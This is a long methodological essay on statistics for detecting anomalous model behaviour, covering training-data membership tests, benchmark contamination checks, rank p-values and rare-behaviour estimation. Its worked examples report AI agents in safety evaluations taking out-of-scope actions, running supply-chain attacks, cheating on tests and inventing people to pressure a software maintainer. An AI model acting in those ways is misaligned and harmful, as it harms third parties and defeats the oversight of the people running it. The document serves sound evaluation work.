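The exact counterfactual does not isolate the effect of any one document either. The two runs differ by 7,814 inserted documents, so a given paper may have become more likely because of the others. The held-out partners show the size of this effect, since the model never trained on them and their average log-probability still rose by 0.0243, with a standard deviation of 0.0286. This variation is much larger than the noise from the data order. Retraining the reference with more random orders would not remove it, but using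 a counterfactual that left out only one document would.

### Documents that gained without being inserted

The shift was largest for arXiv papers, which made up 90% of the inserted tokens. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 on average, compared with 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. Inserting an arXiv paper raised its gain by only another 0.0232. A gain of 0.04 on a single arXiv paper would therefore not be unusual, even if the model had never trained on that paper.

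This explains why setting a threshold for each domain raised the true-positive rate from 3.8% to 16.5%. With a single threshold, high-scoring arXiv papers that were never inserted determine its value, and documents from other sources must exceed it too. With separate thresholds, the true-positive rate is 52.0% for StackExchange posts, 12.7% and 8.5% for two groups of Wikipedia pages, 5.5% for full arXiv papers and 2.8% for shortened ones. Most of the improvement therefore comes from short, formulaic posts, and most long papers remain undetectable. The separate thresholds are also less certain than a single one would be, because 1% of 1,000 held-out posts is only 10 posts.

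Testing a collection of documents makes the error worse if the comparison documents come from the wrong domain. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that had never been inserted into the training data with StackExchange posts, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding documents makes the average more precise, but the average still includes the difference between arXiv and StackExchange.

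The remedy is to subtract twice:

effect of training on a document = (its gain between the two models) − (the gain of a matched document that neither model trained on)

This is the same calculation as the remainder in the two-way table of models and inputs. Even an excellent reference model needs comparison inputs. In this experiment, using the counterfactual alone would have roughly doubled the apparent effect, from 0.0221 to 0.0464.

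Some documents also have noisier scores than others. A short post has fewer tokens to average over, so its reference ratio is less precise. The researchers therefore tried dividing each document's ratio by its standard error:

standardised ratio = mean token difference / (standard deviation of the token differences / √effective number of tokens)

The effective number of tokens is lower than the actual number because neighbouring tokens tend to differ in the same direction. With the exact counterfactual, standardising the ratio raised the true-positive rate from 3.8% to 8.8% with one threshold, and from 16.5% to 31.4% with a threshold per domain. The researchers had specified only the plain reference ratio in advance, so the results for the standardised ratio and the separate thresholds are exploratory.

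The standardised ratio is easy to misuse because it looks like a z-score. A cutoff of 2.33 flagged 48% of documents that were never inserted, rather than the 1% expected under a standard normal distribution, because the other insertions had raised these documents' scores. The cutoff has to come from the scores of real, matched non-members.

### Adding more reference models

With a single reference model, the analyst can't tell how much models normally vary on a particular text. Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of adding more references. They trained over 4,000 models resembling GPT-2, an early language model, with 10 million to a billion parameters. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of web pages, so for every page, some models had trained on it and others had not.

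For a model with 140 million parameters, increasing the number of reference models from 1 to 8 raised the AUROC by a relative 13.3%. Going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.2%. The AUROC was 0.683 with 128 references, which implies it was at most about 0.56 with one, and it stayed below 0.7 for every number of references tested.

One retrained reference did much better than that in the OLMo 2 experiment. The studies used different models and texts, so we can't compare the numbers directly, but the references' similarity to the target probably matters too. Hayes and colleagues' references were trained on only about half of the target's training examples, while the retrained OLMo 2 model started from the same checkpoint as the target and was then trained on almost exactly the same data. An analyst with a fixed budget may therefore do better with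 one very similar reference than with several loosely similar ones, although neither study tested this trade-off.

How much references can help also depends on how the target was trained, because better references can't recover a trace of a document that the model barely retained. In models trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the AUROC with 128 references ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with size. When the researchers trained a smaller model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

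### Cheap substitutes for a retrained model

Most analysts can't retrain a model, but if the developer has published the base checkpoint, which is the model before its final training, they can compare with that instead. This requires only one extra run per text. The comparison corrects for the difficulty of the text, but the difference still includes every effect of the final training. For example, it could show that the coding agent acquired its habit of leaving the directory during final training, but not which part of that training was responsible.

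An intermediate checkpoint is more useful, especially one from just before the suspected cause. Banaei and colleagues compared the two OLMo 2 runs every 1,000 updates. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 updates had an effect of 0.0843 at the first checkpoint after insertion, but only 21% of that effect remained at the end of the stage. An investigator with the training log should therefore look at checkpoints close to the suspected event, because the final model may have lost most of the evidence.

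Another substitute for a comparison model is to write several near copies of the document, for instance by replacing a few words with synonyms, and check whether the model assigns the original a much higher probability. Suppose the original has an average log-probability of −2.42 and the copies average −2.60. The gap of 0.18 might exist because the model was trained on the document. It might also exist because the author chose better words than the analyst did, in which case a model that had never seen the document would show a gap too.

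Like the published checkpoint, neighbouring texts control for the topic and most of the difficulty, but they can't show what the model would have done without the document. Hayes and colleagues list the method among the weaker attacks that don't use reference models, and note that current attacks often barely beat guessing in controlled tests. If both neighbouring texts and a checkpoint are available, the analyst can check whether the gap between the original and its neighbours is wider in the target than in the checkpoint. A gap caused by the quality of the wording should appear in both models.

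### Predicting one benchmark from another

Sometimes the analyst can't see log-probabilities and knows only how many questions a model answers correctly. The analyst may suspect that the model trained on a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions), which would make its score overstate its ability. ConStat, a test that Jasper Dekoninck, Mark Niklas Müller and Martin Vechev published in 2024, uses other models to predict what the score should have been.

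The test needs a second benchmark that measures the same skill and that the suspect model is unlikely to have trained on, such as newly written questions. ConStat uses the reference models to convert scores on the new questions into expected scores on the public ones, because the new questions may be harder and subtracting one score from the other would not account for that. If a model is at a certain percentile of the reference models on the new questions, its expected score on the public ones is the score at the same percentile there.

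Suppose five reference models get 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of the new questions right, and 45, 52, 60, 71 and 80% of the public ones. The suspect model gets 50% of the new questions right, the same as the median reference model, so we would expect it to get 60% of the public ones right. It gets 72%, an excess of 12 points. ConStat repeatedly resamples the questions and models to estimate whether an excess that large could be due to chance.

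The reference models may have trained on the public benchmark too. If they all gained 12 points from doing so, the expected score would rise by 12 points and the excess would disappear. ConStat therefore tests each reference model against the others and removes it if it looks contaminated. This works when only a few references are contaminated. If most have trained on the benchmark to a similar degree, the public questions appear easier than they are, and a clean model may look unusually weak.

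Later work raises doubts about contamination tests on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that brief reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, could hide the signs that many tests rely on. When researchers trained an already capable reasoning model on benchmark questions with worked solutions, most tests performed close to chance. The contaminated models also became more confident on similar questions they had never seen.

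Most of those tests look for signs of memorisation, so the result does not show that ConStat fails in the same way. But it suggests a problem for ConStat, because if training on worked solutions also improves a model's answers to similar new questions, its scores on both benchmarks will rise and the excess will shrink. Whether to call that contamination depends on what you want to know, since the model has seen the test but its score may no longer overstate how well it handles similar questions.

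### Models that are not independent

ConStat's reference models can share a fault because many models train on overlapping web pages, some descend from the same base checkpoint, and others learned from a stronger model's outputs (distillation). If six of eight comparison models were distilled from the same model, an unusual answer that all six give may have only one origin.

We can calculate how much this reduces the evidence. Suppose n models have scores with the same variance and a correlation of r between every pair. The variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single score. Independent models would give 1/n, so the number of independent models that would produce an equally precise average is

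effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight models with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation never raises this effective number above 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have an average correlation of 0.77, at which three models count as about 1.2.

A rank p-value is valid even when the models' scores are dependent, provided the case is as closely related to the comparison models as they are to each other. The scores are then exchangeable, so with eight comparison models, a non-anomalous case ranks highest one time in nine. The p-value can be too low if the comparison models form a family and the case comes from outside it. For example, if the family's scores have a correlation of 0.6, the case's score is independent of them, and all the scores are normally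 distributed with the same mean and variance, a non-anomalous case ranks highest about 25% of the time. The analyst would be mistaking a difference between families for an anomaly in one model.

If the four other models in the coding example are versions of one company's model, their results mainly reflect how that company trains its agents. To estimate r, the analyst can run the models on many ordinary tasks, subtract from each score the typical score of models from other families on that task, and correlate what remains. It is simpler to choose one model per family, or to average each family's results and count the average as a single comparison.

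A counterfactual comparison requires the opposite of this advice. To isolate the effect of 500 training tasks, we want a reference that shares everything else with the case, so another version of the same model can be an excellent choice. That version can be nearly useless for learning what capable models generally do on a task, because for that we want models that share as little as possible apart from their ability to do it.

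### One peer is not enough

A September 2026 example shows that comparing a model with a single peer settles little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, on targets outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

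Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, which is worrying whatever the cause. But with Sol as the only peer, we can't tell whether Astra's rate is unusually high for a capable model or Sol's is unusually low, and the rank p-value can't be lower than 1/2. A third model, GPT-5.5, which came before Sol, completed no such attacks, so Sol's rate looks high by comparison. All three models come from OpenAI, so we don't know whether another developer's model of similar ability would behave like Astra.

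The rates also depend on both inclination and skill, because the score counts completed attacks. A less able model might try just as often and fail. An analyst could separate the two by counting attempts as well as completions.

OpenAI's own evaluations rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

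Both sets of results could be right if Astra stays within its limits more reliably than Sol on most tasks but breaks them more often in the kind of situation that AISI simulated. Neither a single overall ranking nor a single test would reveal such an interaction between model and input. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its new model is an improvement, which is a reason for outside evaluators to repeat its tests. Even so, the disagreement shows that "Astra is worse than Sol" is too broad a conclusion to draw from the AISI figures.

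### Matching settings, tools and prompts

Two models are comparable only if they are tested with the same prompt, tools, permissions and limits on time and computing. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If one agent can make 300 tool calls and another only 50, the first has more opportunities to leave its directory.

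Small changes in the prompt can also matter. Help Net Security reports that when AISI rewrote its instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. The 29.2% figure therefore describes Astra under particular instructions. AISI had also switched off the safeguards designed to block such activity, so an ordinary user of the released model would face different conditions.

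Models tested under the same settings can still end up in different conversations. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never got the reply. Comparing only the runs in which nobody asked would not be fair, since asking is part of Astra's behaviour and may be connected to whether it later attacks. A better test would give every model the same reply at the same point, or send Astra a clear refusal and see whether the attacks stop.

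The same care applies to software differences that seem irrelevant. Banaei and colleagues found that their OLMo 2 model and AI2's had used different implementations of one calculation during scoring. They rescored 327 documents with a single implementation and concluded that the discrepancy accounted for at most 2% of the effect. They also gave both models the same further training before comparing them as chat assistants, because AI2's published assistant might have differed for other reasons. After that training, 89% of the original effect remained.

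Text format caused a larger error in the same study. In one group of pairs, the inserted paper came from its LaTeX source and the held-out partner came from a PDF. AI2's model, which had trained on neither, distinguished the inserted papers from the held-out ones with an AUROC of 0.84. When the researchers scored both papers in the same format, the AUROC fell to about chance. Running the reference model by itself is a simple way to find such mistakes, since it should not be able to tell the cases apart.

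### Peer groups change with each generation

A behaviour that is extreme among this year's models may be normal among next year's. AISI tested whether agents could take over a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A successful run by GPT-6 Astra is remarkable compared with Sol's results but only slow compared with those of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took a median of 15.4 hours against GPT-6 Astra's 42.6.

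An analyst can choose peers by release date or by ability, and these may give different groups. AISI found that on cyber tasks two recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the analyst wants to know whether one of the two behaves strangely for its ability, those older closed models are better peers than closed models released in the same month. The analyst should measure ability on tasks other than the one being examined, to avoid overmatching.

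A newer peer group can also make a fault look acceptable. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. Among these peers, a model that tries to cheat in 10% of tests is unremarkable. If the next generation tries in 20%, a model that still tries in 12.6% will look well behaved even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

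Keeping some older models in the peer group makes this drift visible. The analyst should run them again under the new settings, because their original tests may have used different tools or instructions. Models with downloadable weights are especially useful, since the analyst can store a copy that no company can withdraw or update. For the agent's 9 tool calls, the analyst might report that none of four named models, each in a stated version, made that many calls on this task in October 2026. A colleague who repeats the test a year later can then tell whether the agent or its peers have changed.

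## How many comparisons a verdict needs

None of the four other models made 9 calls outside the directory, but four comparisons are too few to show that a case is very unusual. With n comparisons, the lowest possible rank p-value is 1/(n + 1), for a case that outscores all of them. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 comparisons, 0.01 takes 99, and 0.001 takes 999.

These are minimums, and an analyst usually needs more comparisons. Suppose only 1 in 200 normal cases would score as high as the case being judged. Against 99 comparisons, that case outscores them all 61% of the time, which gives a p-value of 0.01. If a single comparison reaches its score, the p-value rises to 0.02. Against 999 comparisons, its p-value is 0.01 or lower 97% of the time.

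Some set sizes are inefficient. With 38 comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, a case must outscore every comparison to be flagged, so the false-positive rate is only 1/39, or 2.6%. With 39, the analyst can also flag cases that one comparison outscores, since 2/40 is exactly 0.05. The efficient sizes for a 5% threshold are therefore 19, 39, 59 and so on.

### Why the rank p-value is valid

Suppose the case is normal and exchangeable with its n comparisons, and no two scores are equal. Sort the n + 1 scores from highest to lowest. Every ordering is equally likely, so the case has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of landing in each position. If it lands in position R, then R − 1 comparisons outscore it and its rank p-value is R/(n + 1). This is at most α when R is at most α(n + 1), which happens with probability

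⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

where the brackets mean rounding down. If some scores are equal, we can break the ties at random and the same argument applies. The rank p-value treats every tied comparison as if it had outscored the case, so ties can only make it larger.

The proof holds for any distribution of scores, and even for a poor score, but it requires the analyst to compute the score in the same way for the case and the comparisons. This is easy to get wrong when the score comes from a detector fitted to a trusted set. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest trusted input. Every trusted input is at distance 0 from itself, so a new input ranked against the same trusted inputs will come out highest even when it is normal. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, avoid this by splitting the clean data in two. They fit the detector to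 one part and rank new cases against the other, so only the second part counts towards n.

### Lucky and unlucky reference sets

The proof treats the comparisons as random, so the 5% false-positive rate is an average over all the reference sets the analyst might have collected. If the analyst collects one set and uses it for a year, the false-positive rate for that set may differ from 5%.

We can work out how much this rate varies. With 99 comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, the analyst flags a case if it outscores the fifth-highest comparison. Replace each comparison's score with the share of normal cases that would score above it. If the comparisons are independent and the scores are continuous, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the actual false-positive rate is the fifth-smallest of them. In general, as Bates and colleagues explain, the rate follows a beta distribution:

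false-positive rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

Across reference sets, the rate here follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of reference sets give a rate above 5%, and one in twenty gives a rate above 9%.

Stricter thresholds increase the relative error in the false-positive rate. With 99 comparisons and a threshold of 0.01, the rate depends entirely on the highest comparison. It exceeds 2% for about one reference set in seven and 3% for about one in twenty. With n comparisons and a threshold of α, the standard deviation of the rate divided by its mean is roughly 1/√(nα), so reducing this ratio to 25% at a threshold of 0.01 requires about 1,600 comparisons.

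An analyst who wants more assurance from one reference set can use a stricter cutoff. With 99 comparisons, flagging only cases with a rank p-value of 0.02 or lower keeps the actual false-positive rate below 5% for 96% of reference sets. Bates and colleagues adjust all the p-values at once so that they are valid at every threshold for at least 90% of reference sets. With 1,000 comparisons, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. With 100 comparisons, the lowest possible p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.045, so small sets lose most of their power.

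This is worthwhile when an analyst will judge thousands of outputs against the same set. For a single case and a freshly collected set, the average guarantee accounts for chance variation in both, so the ordinary rank p-value is enough.

### Using an assumption about the shape of the scores

Neuropsychologists often have one patient with a rare brain injury and perhaps five healthy people to compare them with. The lowest rank p-value with five comparisons is 1/6, so ranks can't show that the patient is unusual. John Crawford and David Howell proposed another test in 1998, which assumes that normal scores follow a normal distribution:

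t = (case − mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

The mean and the standard deviation s come from the n comparisons alone. The analyst compares t with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root accounts for the natural variation of the case, and the 1/n accounts for the error in the estimated mean. The t distribution has thicker tails than the normal distribution because s is also an estimate.

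With five comparisons and a case 2.5 standard deviations above their mean, t is 2.5/√1.2, or 2.28, and the one-sided p-value is 0.042. Looking up 2.5 in a normal table would give 0.006. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of a person who tastes words, used the t-test for this reason and states that z-scores overstate how abnormal a case is with fewer than 50 controls.

| Comparisons | Lowest rank p-value | Standard deviations needed for p = 0.05 | Standard deviations needed for p = 0.01 |
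|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 2.34 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1.92 | 2.96 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1.77 | 2.60 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 1.69 | 2.43 |
| Normal table | – | 1.64 | 2.33 |

The test can therefore reach 0.01 with five comparisons, but only if the case is very far from them and the scores are normally distributed. *Recovery from Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa and Associations with Diurnal Patterns* describes the test as controlling the false-positive rate whatever the number of controls, which is true under that assumption. Counts of an agent's actions are rarely normally distributed. Most runs have few outside calls and a few runs have many, so high scores are more common than a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation implies.

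Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution, a standard example of strong skew, and the analyst has enough comparisons to estimate the mean and standard deviation almost exactly. A test meant to flag 5% of ordinary cases then flags 7.1%, one meant to flag 1% flags 3.6%, and one meant to flag 0.1% flags 1.7%. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the error comes from the shape of the distribution. *Disentangling interoception* describes the test as fairly robust to non-normal scores even with about five controls. That seems reasonable at a threshold of 5% but not at 0.1%.

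Davis and Hamilton (2021), in *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*, describe the same error in measurements of the eye's electrical response. Response sizes are usually skewed towards high values, so limits based on a mean and a standard deviation flag large normal responses as abnormal and miss small abnormal ones. A common remedy is to take logarithms first.

The choice of scale can decide the verdict. Suppose the four other models made 1, 2, 3 and 5 outside calls. Their mean is 2.75 and their standard deviation is 1.71, so the coding agent's 9 calls are 3.66 standard deviations above the mean. A normal table gives a p-value of about 0.0001. Crawford and Howell's test gives 0.023 on the raw counts, but 0.067 if the analyst first adds 1 to every count and takes logarithms. The rank p-value is 0.20 on either scale.

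Four scores are too few to tell which scale is right, so the analyst should choose the scale using other tasks before looking at the case. Repeating the test with different controls also makes sense where possible. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia* compared each participant with young controls, older controls and both groups together, and reached the same classification each time.

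### Why three-sigma rules fail in small sets

Analysts often put all their scores in one list, calculate the mean and standard deviation, and flag any score more than three standard deviations from the mean. This rule can never flag anything in a list of ten or fewer scores, because an extreme score pulls the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation.

Let n now be the number of scores including the case, and let d be the distance from the case to the mean of all n scores. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d. Their squares then add up to at least d²/(n − 1), which happens when they are all equal. The squares of all n deviations therefore add up to at least d² + d²/(n − 1), or d²n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the smallest possible value of s², and rearranging gives

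d / s ≤ (n − 1) / √n

With 10 scores, the limit is 9/√10, or 2.85. If nine runs made no outside calls and the tenth made a million, the tenth would still be only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. The rule can flag a case only if there are at least 11 scores, which raises the limit to 3.02. Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 when it calculates a standard deviation. The limit is then √(n − 1), which is exactly 3 for 10 scores, so a rule that requires more than 3 still flags nothing.

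If we include the coding agent's 9 in the list with 1, 2, 3 and 5, it is 1.58 standard deviations above the mean, and no score in a list of five can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. Calculating the mean and standard deviation without the case being judged, as Crawford and Howell's test does, avoids this limit.

### Behaviours that either happen or don't

For many behaviours the score is yes or no. Suppose the coding agent opened a file of passwords, and no agent did so in 20 comparison runs. The rank p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, but we also want to know how common the behaviour could be among normal runs.

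If its true rate is r, the chance of seeing it in none of n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a behaviour appears in none of 20 normal runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 13.9%. A behaviour that occurs in one normal run in eight could therefore be missing from all 20. The limit is higher than the p-value because it depends on what this particular set of 20 runs can rule out, while the p-value is an average over all the sets the analyst could have drawn.

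The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. It gives 15% for 20 runs, which is slightly too high, and 3% for 100 runs, which is almost exact. At 95% confidence, one run without the behaviour rules out only rates above 95%, and the analyst needs 299 such runs to show that the rate is below 1%.

When the behaviour does occur, exact binomial limits work the same way. The upper limit is the rate above which a count this low or lower would be improbable, and the lower limit is the rate below which a count this high or higher would be improbable. The coding agent made 9 or more outside calls in 11 of 19 reruns, which gives 95% limits of 34% and 80%. The counterfactual agent, trained without the suspect tasks, did so in 1 of 19, with limits of 0.1% and 26%. Both ranges are wide, but they don't overlap, so 19 reruns of each agent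 are enough to tell the two apart.

Detecting rare behaviours takes far more runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, a difference between the models that did not appear in the single-response test.

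A language model judged which responses were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of responses grows. If it wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless responses as harmful, about 63% of safe requests would appear to produce at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, another model in the study, the figure was only 17.9%, which suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses. An analyst who finds one or two occurrences among thousands of runs should read them before using the count.

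Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version and then corrected for the change:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ (probability of response i under the original model / its probability under the altered model) × hᵢ

where k is the number of responses and hᵢ is 1 if response i is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that is 1,000 times more probable under the altered version therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful response. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers could check it only for rates that 10,000 ordinary samples can measure. Even ten harmful responses in 10,000 leave 95% limits of about 0.05% and 0.18%.

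### Why laboratories use 120 people

Clinical laboratories usually define the normal range of a blood test as the central 95% of results from healthy people, which leaves 2.5% beyond each limit. Guidelines recommend testing at least 120 people from each group that needs its own range. *Assay performance verification and reference interval establishment for PIVKA-II*, a recent study of a cancer marker, still applies this minimum.

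Davis and Hamilton explain where the figure of 120 comes from. Finding a 2.5% limit by ranking takes at least 39 people, since 1/40 is 0.025. But with only 39, the limit is the most extreme result, so one unusual result can move it a long way. With 120, a laboratory can calculate a 90% confidence interval for each limit from the ranks, without assuming a distribution.

We can almost derive the 120 from the rule of three. The highest result can serve as the top of that confidence interval only if there is at most a 5% chance that every result falls below the true upper limit. With n people this chance is 0.975ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 119. The rule of three approximates this as 3/0.025 = 120. With 120 people, the confidence interval runs from the seventh-highest result to the highest, so the limit is still not very precise.

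The figure therefore depends on the 2.5%. With the same confidence, setting a threshold at the top 1% of normal scores takes 299 comparisons, and setting it at the top 0.1% takes 2,995. The figure also depends on how widely the scores vary. Davis and Hamilton want the confidence interval for a limit to be less than a fifth as wide as the normal range. That may take only 55 people if the results are normally distributed, but many more than 120 if they are highly skewed. *An innovative approach based on real-world big data mining* likewise calls 120 far from enough for some highly variable measures.

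Laboratories can't always find 120 suitable people. According to *Development of a formula for estimated glomerular filtration rate in pregnant women*, the guidelines allow as few as 20 in such cases. *Folate Receptor Alpha Autoantibodies in Early Pregnancy* presents its results for groups of 39 and 6 women more cautiously, as descriptive only. The coding agent's 39 installation tasks call for similar caution. They are just enough for a rank p-value of 0.025, and partial pooling can make the estimated rate more stable, but they can't support a precise threshold.

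### Extrapolating beyond the highest comparison

An analyst who needs a p-value below 1/(n + 1) can fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this to predict how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone has tested. For each test prompt they measure p, the probability that the model shows the behaviour, and turn it into a score:

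ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, suggests that log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line for high scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the line puts the top 1% of prompts at a score of −2 or more and the top 0.1% at −1.5 or more. Prompts with these scores have a 0.06% and a 1.1% probability of producing the behaviour. The score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer, so one prompt in 100,000 should score at least −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 19%. The analyst would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the behaviour about one time in five, without having tested any prompt nearly that bad.

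Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts using prompts meant to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, though 72% were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

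Most of these probabilities were tiny because the researchers measured how likely the model was to produce one exact sentence. In a smaller test, they instead counted any response containing a key word, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method therefore works much better for some behaviours than for others.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the tested prompts include the kinds that produce the highest scores. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were adversarial. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no adversarial prompts, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, a line fitted to it describes only the ordinary prompts.

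The assumptions also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the worst of 2,050 others by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the second set was only about eight times larger. They propose training the model until its scores follow the line, which can help a developer but not an analyst judging an existing output.

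Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions of worst-case risk on unseen prompts, but their test was easier. They rewrote 309 requests 25 times each and split the rewrites at random into two sets, so nearly every request had versions in both.

If the line's forecast is too low for normal cases, using the same line to judge a case gives a p-value that is also too low. Suppose a run makes 25 outside calls, the highest of 999 comparisons made 12, and the line gives a p-value of one in a million. The data alone support a p-value no lower than 0.001. The smaller number is valid only if the 999 comparisons didn't miss a rare kind of normal task, such as rebuilding a whole system. The analyst should report both numbers and state this assumption.

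### What counts as one comparison

All these calculations assume that we have counted the comparisons correctly. For example, the coding agent's 9 calls are one score from one run, not nine pieces of evidence, because an agent that has found a useful folder will probably open several files in it.

AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 shows why it matters what is counted. AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions but states that they "were not separate incidents". In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. Creating the identities and sending the messages were steps in one plan.

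Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), with 95% limits of about 4% and 15% if the runs were independent. They took 19 such actions in total, or 15.6 per hundred runs, which is higher than the share of runs because some runs included more than one.

The choice has a larger effect when we compare models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in 35 runs. If the 19 actions were independent and both models were equally prone to them, the chance of Sol taking two or fewer would be about 0.0016. But Mythos 5's 17 actions happened in nine runs and Sol's two in one, so the fair comparison is 9 of 43 runs against 1 of 35. An exact test then gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.017, roughly ten times higher.

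Even that is probably too low. One agent left instructions on a public website for reusing its accounts and files, and agents in later runs found and used them. Those later runs might have gone differently if the first agent had left nothing behind. Some runs also shared a common cause because AISI had misconfigured the task, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope.

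The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. Pooling those runs gives an upper limit of 6.6% on their rate of unsanctioned actions. But if each model had about nine runs, the upper limit for any one of them is about 28%, which is higher than the 21% of runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. The exercise therefore doesn't show that any particular one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

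Repeated runs of the same task cause a similar problem. Suppose the analyst runs 40 tasks 25 times each and compares a case from a new task with all 1,000 runs. If the case outscores them all, the formula gives a rank p-value of 0.001. But if runs of the same task always have the same score, the analyst has only 40 different comparisons, and a normal new task would score highest one time in 41. The formula for the effective number of related models also works for the 25 runs of a task. On a code benchmark mentioned earlier, the correlation between runs of the same task ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. At those two values, the 1,000 runs would estimate an average about as precisely as 66 and 42 independent runs, respectively.

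Medical researchers face this problem when they measure both eyes of each person or include twins. *ISCEV standard full-field ERG reference limits from 407 healthy subjects* used data from twins and recalculated its limits with one twin from each pair left out. Similarly, an analyst with 1,000 runs of 40 tasks can pick one run per task at random, before looking at the scores, and rank the case against those 40. The remaining runs can still show how much scores vary within each task, but a p-value below 1/41 would require more tasks.

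## False alarms from screening and from choosing the comparison afterwards

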